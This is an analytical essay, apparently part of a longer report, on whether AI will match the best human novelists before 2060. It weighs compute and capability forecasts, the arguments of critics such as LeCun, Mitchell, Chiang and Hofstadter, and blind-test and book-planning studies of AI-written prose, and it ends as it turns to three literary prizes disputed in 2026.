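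An index like this works only because scores on different benchmarks rise together, which is the best statistical evidence for general ability. A model that answers more physics questions usually writes better code as well. But the best-known benchmarks use questions with known answers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes three of them: Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in many fields; FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days; and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A correlation among these three shows only that ability carries over from one checkable subject to another.

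Neither METR's time horizons nor Epoch's index measures literary or philosophical quality. There is no way to convert index points into writing quality, so nobody can say how much closer, if at all, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra brought AI to writing a great novel.

### The slow argument

People can accept all these doubts and still answer yes. People write great novels using their brains, which are physical systems, and nobody has found a law of nature that reserves this ability for brains. On this view, AI researchers have 33 years to find a method that works, and it doesn't have to be a larger version of today's methods.

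Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, defends a version of this case. He finds no law that limits language models the way physics prevents a tower or hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. People have repeatedly predicted limits that models later passed, and Carlini was one of them. Around 2021 he thought that training a model to predict the next token could never produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth, but has no idea what it will be.

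Carlini therefore asks for very wide error bars. He wouldn't have been surprised if, within three to five years, models beat human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks, or if they just improved at an ordinary pace and got cheaper. His example of a plateau is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and somebody extrapolating in the mid-1960s might have expected a moon base. The share then halved, and fifty years later nobody had returned to the moon.

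Error bars this wide make almost any five-year forecast defensible. They matter less for the forecast that AI will match the best humans before 2060, because a plateau that began in 2030 could last twenty years and still leave ten for a new method. The space programme is the worrying precedent because its plateau lasted half a century. But it lasted because governments stopped paying, and a company that expects to sell automated intellectual work has a stronger reason to keep funding AI than anyone had to keep funding moon landings.

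Computing power gives a sense of how much room the longer deadline provides. Genewein and colleagues break its recent growth into three yearly factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms that need less computation to reach the same result. Multiplied together, they give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". The spending factor can't last. At 2.5 a year, spending would grow more than 9,500-fold in a decade, to many times the output of the world economy. Now suppose that spending stops growing, researchers find no better algorithms, and only hardware keeps improving at 1.5 a year. By 2060 the same money would still buy about 650,000 times as much computation, an increase that the tenfold rate delivers in under six years. This assumes that a trend which has lasted six decades lasts three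 more, and chipmakers may run into physical limits before then.

Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows for certain whether more computation will lead to proportionally better work. If each equal step in ability requires ten times the computation, exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress. They also think AI progress under the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

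Several signs suggest that AI computing capacity will soon grow more slowly. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Much of that growth came from resources that already existed, such as factories making graphics chips for video games and a vast stock of digital text, and some of these advantages will run out. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press. Epoch estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. One change of Nvidia chip generation had raised capacity per chip eightfold, but the next should raise it only about 2.2-fold. Power stations and grid connections also take years to build.

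Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning has become much more expensive to scale up. When reinforcement learning took 1% of a training budget, a developer could increase it tenfold and raise the total bill by only 9%. When it takes half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the bill 5.5 times as large. Developers have already reached about that point, so they can't repeat the earlier, cheap increase.

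Some forecasters expect slow progress because models lack certain abilities. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn from one job and use it in the next. A novelist may learn something from each of three failed books, whereas a model begins its fourth book with the same parameters as its first. Amodei doubts that this is a deep problem. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarizes interviews, he regards lengthening a model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once, as a matter of engineering. A model with enough context could reread its failed novels and their reviews, though rereading may not change a writer's judgement as much as years of practice do.

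Karpathy's view of current systems changed quickly. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that by December 2025, new coding agents had persuaded him that an earthquake was hitting his profession. His original estimate of a decade pointed to 2035, so even the sceptical position in this exchange fell 25 years before 2060.

### From checkable tasks to novels

The premise that general ability carries over to every kind of intellectual work is the weakest, and Amodei has come close to conceding this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced as he expected, give or take a year or two. But according to Stellar Moments, he added that if a fundamental gap remained, it would most likely appear in work that is hard to verify, such as writing a great novel.

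Progress so far fits that worry. Bengio and colleagues found that reasoning models brought striking gains in fields where answers are easy to check. In late November 2026, *AI #196*, a later issue of TheZvi, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same issue called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one newsletter's opinion, and blind tests on short passages have given more favourable results. Still, if ability carried over freely from mathematics to writing, a system that could help prove the Riemann Hypothesis should write well enough that nobody would call its writing bad.

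Proponents reply that transfer can be real even if it is weaker than direct training. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that gains in biology, physics and mathematics have matched those in programming. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. The models had to choose their own approach, so the result shows more than skill at following instructions. But a numerical score still determined who had done better, and the models could use it to see which ideas worked, whereas a novelist has no such score.

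Another reply is that unverifiable work has many verifiable parts. A program can check whether the dates in a novel agree, whether a dead character speaks in a later chapter, and whether an essay quotes its sources correctly. Training on enough such parts might improve the whole. But these are mostly the parts a copy-editor handles, and a book can pass every check and still be dull. Tests of professional work go somewhat further. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes one in which a model must produce legal work that meets every requirement of a detailed brief. A lawyer can write down in advance what a good memorandum must contain, but nobody has managed to do this for a great novel.

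The most effective reply is that even slow progress in literature could be enough. Suppose that AI started from roughly nothing in 2020 and reaches top human level in checkable work in 2030. If it covers the same distance in literature at a third of that speed, it reaches top human level there in 2050. At a fifth of the speed, it does so in 2070. To get there before 2060, it needs more than a quarter of the speed. These figures are invented, and literature may have further to go than mathematics, but they show how little transfer the optimists need. A sceptic has to argue that transfer is very weak or stops at some level, because AI could improve more slowly in literature than in mathematics and still match the best writers before 2060.

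The AI Futures argument is that automated researchers could get around the problem by discovering how to train literary judgement directly. This is partly circular, because finding a better training method requires telling which of two methods produced the better novels, so an automated researcher would already need the judgement it is trying to create. Human readers could judge the novels instead, but only as fast as they can read them.

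### Commercial interests

Several of these speakers profit if others believe them. Amodei runs a publicly traded company whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of his November plan (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). OpenAI sells the systems whose progress it reports. Carlini disclosed that he would join Anthropic a week after publishing his essay. METR is an independent non-profit, but its November report relied on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

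These interests don't all favour exaggeration. Amodei is asking for legal limits on his own industry, and Parekh reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. But a warning that a product is becoming dangerously capable also advertises it. Amodei's spending is more cautious than his forecasts. Fortune reports that Anthropic buys less computing capacity than its largest rivals because a small error could ruin the company. Amodei explains that he is surer of the technology than of when the revenue will arrive.

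Outsiders can test the companies' claims about code and mathematics, at least for models that are on sale. But neither METR nor Epoch has a test for the prediction about extremely good novels.

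## The case that language models will stop short of the best humans

Critics of these forecasts make two arguments. The technical argument is that the way developers build language models limits how good they can become. The other is that great work comes from a writer's experience of life, intention to say something and stake in saying it, all of which a language model may lack. A person can accept either argument without the other, and the two have different consequences for 2060.

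### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. He uses language models and considers them valuable, but he thinks they work because language is unusually easy to predict. Text is made of a limited set of tokens, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. The physical world is continuous and noisy, and nobody can list all the ways a street might look one second from now.

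LeCun thinks language models lack two abilities as a result, according to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The first is predicting the consequences of an action. A person about to cross a road imagines what will happen if she goes now and if she waits. A language model can describe both outcomes, but LeCun thinks it is repeating patterns from its training text rather than simulating what would happen. The second is planning by searching through those consequences. Without this ability, a model picks the plan that sounds best. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models say yes because it is close, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

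He also has a calculation, which DoNews's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second. At the upper figure for text, that makes

text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

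A small child has taken in as much data through their eyes as a model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is less persuasive than it looks, because the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. Someone looking at a wall sees almost the same thing from one second to the next, whereas a page of a good textbook repeats very little. People born blind never receive those 115 terabytes, yet they write and reason as well as anyone else.

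LeCun also exempts much intellectual work from his argument. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as calling language models strong where "language supports reasoning", with code, mathematics and law as his examples. If he is right, the limits he describes will hold back household robots but may not prevent progress on mathematical proofs. Novels fall in between, because they are made of language but the author has to know what a character could see from the doorway and what would happen if she slammed the door.

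Later results count against part of what LeCun predicted. In February 2026 he said that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models can't. That is hard to defend in software, where agents built on language models now complete jobs that take a skilled person hours. His claim has held up better in the physical world. In Seoul that October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that nobody had built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

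His claim about text alone may never be tested properly, because developers now also train their models on images and with reinforcement learning. His one dated prediction is that everyone will see the need for a new approach by early 2027. That date hasn't arrived, but universal agreement looks unlikely, because Anthropic was still reporting faster progress with language models in November 2026.

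### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks can be impressive on average and still make unacceptable mistakes. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, was hitting a wall. As a forecast about progress, this has failed. Capability has risen by about 40 points on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4. A reply to Marcus, preserved on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten under the title *Douglas Hofstadter*, identifies the weak step in his argument. Its writer was close to 50-50 on whether larger models would learn to reason, but couldn't see how current failures proved that later models would fail too.

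The objection that language models are unreliable has held up better. LeCun thinks they will always make things up, because they generate likely words with no built-in check on whether they are true. Even a small error rate makes long work unreliable. If a proof has 300 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole proof is right only about 5% of the time. A checker that catches and corrects nine errors in ten raises this to 74%.

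Mathematics is among language models' best subjects, though on this reasoning it should be their worst, since one false step ruins a proof while a novel can still be good with a few bad sentences. They do well because a system can check its steps and try again. Unreliability is therefore most damaging where nobody can detect the errors.

METR's time horizons give an idea of how far reliability lags behind. In spring 2026 they stood at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%. If both figures belonged to one model, METR's curve from the previous section would have b = 2/3, and the time horizon at 99% success would be

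12 hours / 99^1.5 ≈ 44 seconds.

The curve is a poor guide so far from the data it was fitted to, but the gap is clearly large. It could also close. If the curve kept its shape and horizons continued to double every 4.7 months, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours after about ten doublings, or four years. Naam's evidence suggests that reliability on real research tasks grows more slowly. At a quarter of the speed, the 99% horizon would still reach 12 hours in the early 2040s.

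Great work may also need less reliability than a job does. A novelist can abandon nine manuscripts and still write a masterpiece, and an unreliable system could do the same if someone or something could pick out the right manuscript.

### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that an AI system's success at one task is good evidence of success at another. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, takes its title from a term for systems that do brilliantly on some problems and fail on similar ones. She writes that one skill often predicts related skills in people but may not in AI.

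One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

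Mitchell denies that success on harder problems guarantees success on easier ones. By that reasoning, a system could help prove the Riemann Hypothesis and still fail kiwi problems. Only testing newer models on the altered problems can show whether they can solve them.

Mitchell also warns that models can score well on benchmarks by remembering answers. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier problems. This is a good reason to distrust many test scores. But memorization doesn't explain a proof of an open conjecture, because no solution had been published.

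If Mitchell is right, AI's abilities will remain uneven, and progress in mathematics will be a poor guide to progress in fiction. That counts against the optimists' premise that general ability carries over to every kind of intellectual work. But AI with uneven abilities could still be extremely good at some kinds of work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gives a possible cause of the unevenness. Mitchell quotes his remark from autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "a very fundamental thing". He means that models learn less than people do from each example. He isn't agreeing with LeCun about text, since in 2023 he argued that learning to predict the next word teaches a model about the world.

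In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) compares rats that researchers taught to drive small vehicles in 24 practice sessions with AlphaZero, which played 44 million games during its chess training. Chiang borrows the computer scientist François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, which is how efficiently one gains new skills. He considers AlphaZero highly skilled but not very intelligent.

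AI systems could learn inefficiently and still match the best humans before 2060, because the question is about skill. Inefficient learning matters most where examples are scarce. A program can generate 44 million chess games and record who won each one, but far fewer great novels exist. Higher benchmark scores since 2025 don't refute Sutskever's remark, because developers have also spent much more on training. His remark would no longer hold if a model learned an unfamiliar craft from about as many examples as a talented person needs.

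### Other designs before 2060

Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument doesn't imply a limit on AI in general. According to Brown University (2026), he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", but his own company had just raised over $1 billion to pursue human-level intelligence another way. He therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that his rivals' approach is a dead end, just as Amodei has a commercial interest in claiming the opposite.

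AMI Labs is working on world models, which predict how a situation will change after an action. A system with a world model tries out several sequences of actions in simulation, rejects those that break its safety rules and carries out the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun's version predicts an abstract description of the next state and ignores most of the detail. Similarly, someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but can't say which way or how the light will reflect off the glass. One small model of this type, LeWorldModel, succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as pushing a block into place, which are very far removed from writing a novel.

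But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less than ten years old, and a new design could keep a language model as one part, as LeCun himself proposes. The technical argument supports a no only if nobody finds a way around the flaws in current models by 2060, and none of these critics claims to know that. The optimists can't promise a discovery by then either. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

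### Hofstadter on translation

The other argument starts from what the author brings to a work. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied it to translation in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). He had spent a year translating Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* into English verse. He gave Google Translate a short passage about a couple who have everything in pairs, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which could mean "his car and his car" and loses the point that each partner has one. A French speaker would have added something to show whose car was whose.

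Hofstadter thought Google Translate made mistakes because it related words only to other words. When he translates, he first lets the text call up scenes, memories and ideas, and only then looks for words in the other language. He thought even vastly bigger databases would not help, because they contain no ideas. Machines would translate novels and poems well, he thought, only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are". He regards the brain as a machine, so he considered this possible in principle but "extremely far away".

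Jeffrey Shallit (2018) replied in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* that a translation should be judged by its quality, not by whether the translator works the way a person does. He said that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one.

The war example is inconclusive, because Shallit has presumably been frightened and lost people, and can draw on that. But in a passage that Shallit quotes, Hofstadter himself draws partly on second-hand experiences, ones he has only read about, seen in films or heard about from friends. Similarly, Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, yet some veterans assumed that he had fought. If second-hand experience can help a writer that much, a model trained on millions of people's accounts of their lives also has something to draw on.

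### Hofstadter's reversal

In 2023 Hofstadter told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected computers to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, improved at translation, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He was also astonished that networks in which signals travel in only one direction could do so much, because he had thought deep thinking needed loops.

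His main reason was a test of meaning he had worked out decades earlier. He holds that symbols have meaning when they follow things in the real world consistently over a long time. A program he wrote in the 1960s strung random words into grammatical sentences and failed this test. The new systems often passed it, though they still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). He reasoned that if their words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and that where there are ideas there is thinking and perhaps some degree of consciousness.

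This doesn't refute his 2018 claim that good translation requires ideas, and he still believed it. But better translations convinced him that machines had begun to have ideas, and he gave up his forecast that all this was extremely far away. Part of him now said that AI would eclipse humanity in five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he said he was thinking of changing the year in the title of an old essay about humanity's successors to 2033. The title had once referred to 2493, and later to 2093.

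A famous sceptic's change of mind shows that one of the most careful versions of the argument from experience had failed as a forecast within five years, by its author's own standards. His change of mind doesn't measure AI ability, though, and fear may have influenced his dates.

### Chiang on choices

Chiang's essay, published in *The New Yorker*, applies a similar argument to art. He reasons as follows:

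1. Art results from a great many choices, and the small ones matter as much as the large ones. A fiction writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices.
2. A person who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100 choices.
3. If the program returns a 10,000-word story, it has to fill in for the other 9,900.
4. It can average the choices of other writers, which makes the story bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.
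5. In neither case is the result interesting art.

The count shows only that the user wrote very little of the story. The program chose every word, so the story could still be good. Chiang's conclusion that it is bad depends on step 4, which assumes that a program can only average or imitate. AlphaZero did neither when it learned chess by playing itself, but it could learn from who won each game, and a story has no comparable result. In blind tests, MFA readers slightly preferred passages by models fine-tuned on one author's books, which weakens the charge that model writing is bland. The tests don't address whether it is derivative, because the models were asked to imitate.

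Chiang accepts that a person can make art with AI by making enough choices. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to get 20 for an exhibition. Chiang doubts that companies want to sell tools that demand so much work. A year later, in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said he still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that Chiang conflates the claim that these programs' output lacks value with the claim that nobody can use them to make art. Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees with Chiang that AI writes poor poetry but sees no barrier in the technology itself. Oliver finds it a mystery that systems so good at other things have progressed so poorly in art.

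Chiang's argument about the number of choices rests on his claim that language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see you, he writes, but ChatGPT can't, even when it produces those words, because it feels nothing and wants nothing. On this view, the program's 9,900 choices aren't choices at all. Yet he also grants that computer programs may one day do anything a person can, though not "in the next few years". He wrote that in 2024, so his view is compatible with a yes for 2060.

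### Quality and value

One of Chiang's examples separates the quality of a piece of writing from whether the writer means it, two things his essay often treats together. Google made an advertisement in which a father uses its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete, and many viewers hated it. Chiang observes that if the girl had written the letter herself, it would probably have been indistinguishable from countless others, but it would have been significant because she meant it. Similarly, "I'm sorry" means something only if the person saying it is sorry.

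The same words can therefore differ in value depending on who or what wrote them, even though their quality is the same. The claim that a machine cannot produce a text is a forecast about capability, and a good enough machine would refute it. The claim that the text would be worth less if a machine had produced it could remain true however good machines become, so it doesn't bear on whether AI will reach top human level.

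Comparing blind judges with judges who know each story's origin would show which claim a preference for human stories supports. If the blind judges preferred the human stories, the AI texts themselves would be missing something, perhaps the details that a person notices only by living through an event. If only the judges who knew the origins preferred them, the preference would reflect the value they place on human authorship.

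Hofstadter's later comments involve both claims. Shortly after his reversal, he wrote about a text GPT-4 had generated in his voice, explaining why he wrote his best-known book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". He complained partly that it was misleading, which a better-informed model could correct. But he also said that a chatbot's voice can't replace that of a living, thinking person. That objection would apply even to an accurate text, because it still would not be his own testimony.

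How much a human author matters depends on the kind of work. A proof is worth the same whoever found it. A translation conveys the original author's life and intentions, so it may matter little that an AI translator has none of its own. A machine's memoir would be fiction, however well written. Novels are the disputed case, and a preference for human authors could bias how people judge them. If readers in 2060 choose novels partly for who wrote them, an AI novel could equal the best of its time and still find few readers.

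## Prose from short passages to whole books

In blind tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned models could already compete with gifted young writers in passages of about a page. The evidence on whole books is much weaker. It includes a company's automatic scores for its own model and several prizes whose organizers deny that AI wrote the winning entries.

### Imitating fifty authors

The 50 authors included the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux and the Booker Prize winners Margaret Atwood and George Saunders. For each author, three MFA writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote their own versions of one real passage. They all got the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in the passage. Judges then compared two versions at a time, choosing either the better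 written one or the one closer to the author's style. When judging style, they could also see the original passage.

These are the odds ratios, with the AI's share of the choices in brackets:

| | Style, MFA readers | Quality, MFA readers | Style, general readers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

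Fine-tuning more than doubled the AI's share of the MFA readers' choices on both questions. The two rows aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the prompted results average three models over all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from GPT-4o alone and cover only 30 living authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how far judges agreed with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

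Here A is how often two judges choose the same passage, and C is how often they would do so by chance. For quality, the MFA readers' kappa was 0.41 with prompted passages and 0.67 with fine-tuned ones. When readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, chance agreement is 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51, so a kappa of 0.67 means two MFA readers chose the same passage about 84% of the time.

That is a lot of agreement for such a close overall result. The readers would often have split if the two passages in each pair had been about equally good. They mostly agreed, which means the fine-tuned models clearly beat the MFA writers on some passages and clearly lost on others, rather than being slightly better throughout. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, awards each pair to the passage that most of its three MFA judges preferred. The fine-tuned models won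 56 of the 90 pairs on that count.

The companion paper also examines the judges' reasons. General readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. MFA readers more often quoted particular lines, and they marked passages down for explaining too much. One preferred the AI's imitation of Marilynne Robinson partly for the rhythm of a sentence about the wind dying, the sun sinking and moths settling. The MFA readers' verdicts are more useful for judging whether AI can match the best writers, because a passage that reads easily can still be ordinary.

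### Clichés, detectors and cost

Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never labeled a human passage as AI-generated. The higher Pangram rated the likelihood that AI had written a prompted passage, the less the MFA readers liked it. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever features Pangram detected.

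Clichés explain part of this. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the MFA readers' choices in the prompted passages. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, too little to distinguish from zero. The three stylistic features in the analysis together explained about a quarter of the link, so most of what put the MFA readers off was something else. These results don't fully support the statement in the study's summary that preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed such quirks. The later stages of a chatbot's training probably encourage these habits, and training on one author's books seems to undo them.

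When readers judged quality, they chose the fine-tuned models' writing more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors. These figures mainly reflect the taste of general readers, who outnumbered MFA readers seven to one on each pair. The amount of training text made little difference, and models trained on prolific authors did no better than those trained on authors with a few short books.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would have earned about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text. Somebody still has to plan the book, choose among the passages and edit them into a whole, and the study did not test whether AI could do that work.

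### How much the test left out

Neither the writers nor the models had to invent what happened in their passages. The instructions for one passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, describe a narrator who repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and admires a woman leaping from the North Tower. They also explain the narrator's mixture of awe and loss. Much of what makes the scene disturbing therefore came from Moshfegh, whoever wrote the new version. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the writer still has to choose the words, syntax and voice. Their results support this, since the same instructions produced both good and bad passages. The study provides good evidence about sentences and paragraphs, but little about who can think of a story worth telling.

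Imitation also suited the fine-tuned models, which were trained on an average of 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. The writers chose which authors to imitate and had no time limit, but one of them later said they had seen the task partly as paid labour and had limited time for it. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a Google DeepMind scriptwriting tool, notes that writers tend to find style imitation contrived because they mainly want to develop their own voice. The human passages may therefore not have been the writers' best work.

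Nobody compared the AI passages with the originals on quality, because judges might have recognized the published text or found it online. Paying the acclaimed authors to write new passages would avoid this problem and directly test whether AI can match them.

All the fine-tuned results also depend on only 30 AI passages, one from each model, and each passage was compared with three human versions. The main analysis accounts for correlation between choices by the same reader, but not between judgements of the same passage. The MFA readers' 58% is therefore probably less certain than its published confidence interval suggests.

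All the models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may write better from a prompt alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. But people who choose to take a newspaper quiz are more like the study's general readers, who already preferred the 2024 models' prompted passages, than its MFA readers. The quiz doesn't show whether MFA readers would now prefer prompted AI prose.

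### The writers' reactions

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 MFA writers after telling them which passages were AI-generated. One was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognizing AI writing. Another went back to his own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A writer who had expected only clichés admitted that, line by line, the AI was competent, sometimes funny, and able to understand irony.

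The interviews probably made the AI look stronger than it was. Before each interview, the writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to somebody else's. Writers received no pairs that a human had won, although humans won more than a third of the pairs even against the fine-tuned models.

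One writer compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that American MFA programmes encourage. If that comparison is fair, MFA writers may be easier for a model to match than the authors they were imitating, many of whom are famous for their distinctive styles.

### From a page to a book

Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that models couldn't yet sustain plot, themes and quality over thousands of words, but expected them to learn. One way to help is to make the model plan. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, describe how their company, Pageshift Entertainment, trained a model to do this:

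1. They took about 6,000 out-of-copyright books and had a language model divide the chapters into scenes. The model summarized each scene and scored it for features such as action, dialogue and pacing.
2. The model combined the scenes into chapter summaries, and the chapter summaries into a plan of the whole book. The plan covers the main story arcs, the characters' roles, the rules of the fictional world and about 35 points of style.
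3. From this plan, the model wrote a request that a user might have made for such a book.
4. Training reversed the process. Given only the request, a second model learned to produce the plan, then the plan for each chapter, and finally the text that the human author wrote.

The training data combines AI-generated plans (39%) with human-written book text (60%), so the model learns to write roughly two words of planning for every three words of prose. When it writes a new book, it uses its own plan as input for the chapters, so it is recursive within a single task.

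The company started with a model of 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, that hadn't had the usual chatbot training. That training teaches a model to be honest, answer directly and clear up ambiguity, whereas a novelist has to withhold information, leave questions open and write characters who lie.

Zierstek and colleagues gave their model and its rivals 360 requests for books and scored the first chapters on seven tests. The tests check, for example, whether a mystery is still open at the end of the chapter, whether a character responds when something blocks her goal, and whether the reader can tell whose viewpoint the story follows. A language model extracts facts from the chapter, and fixed rules determine whether it passes. The company's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left a mystery open in 32.2% of its chapters, while each rival did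 so in fewer than 8%.

These results fall well short of the "human-level" writing in the paper's title. A chapter can pass all seven tests and still be dull, because the tests only check for features that good openings tend to have. Zierstek and colleagues use rules because, they say, language models can't reliably tell good writing from bad. But the rules still depend on a language model to find the mystery or the goal. The company also chose the tests it used to compare its model with its rivals', and the scores don't include readers' opinions.

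Results after the first chapter are less encouraging. Zierstek and colleagues rated how closely each chapter followed its plan on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the ratings to percentages. The first chapter scored 73.1% and the last one they evaluated scored 50.8%, with some chapters in between as low as 37.2%. A score of 50% corresponds to a 4 on the scale, not to half the planned events occurring. The company considers this level of adherence too low for reliable book-length generation. A human novelist may abandon a plan for something better, but a model that drifts from its plan may also fail to follow through on what it has led the reader to expect.

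Much of the loss happens before the model has written any of the story. For original fiction, the model's short description of the book scored 93.7% for following the user's request, but the full plan scored only 54.2% for following that description. For fan fiction, which has to respect characters and events from existing stories, the full plan scored only 28.1%.

Fabula, a Google DeepMind tool, also plans a story scene by scene, but its more advanced versions add revision. They generate several candidates for a scene, use a language model as an editor to list each one's strengths and weaknesses, and keep the one it rates highest. In the developers' own evaluations, this produces much better stories, though it takes longer.

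Some of the writers who tried Fabula rejected the idea that one kind of story structure suits every culture. A system that plans according to standard theories of narrative may also become very good at conventional stories without matching the best human writers, because many of the most admired novels break those conventions.

### Three disputed prizes in 2026

In 2026, accusations of AI use affected three well-known literary prizes.

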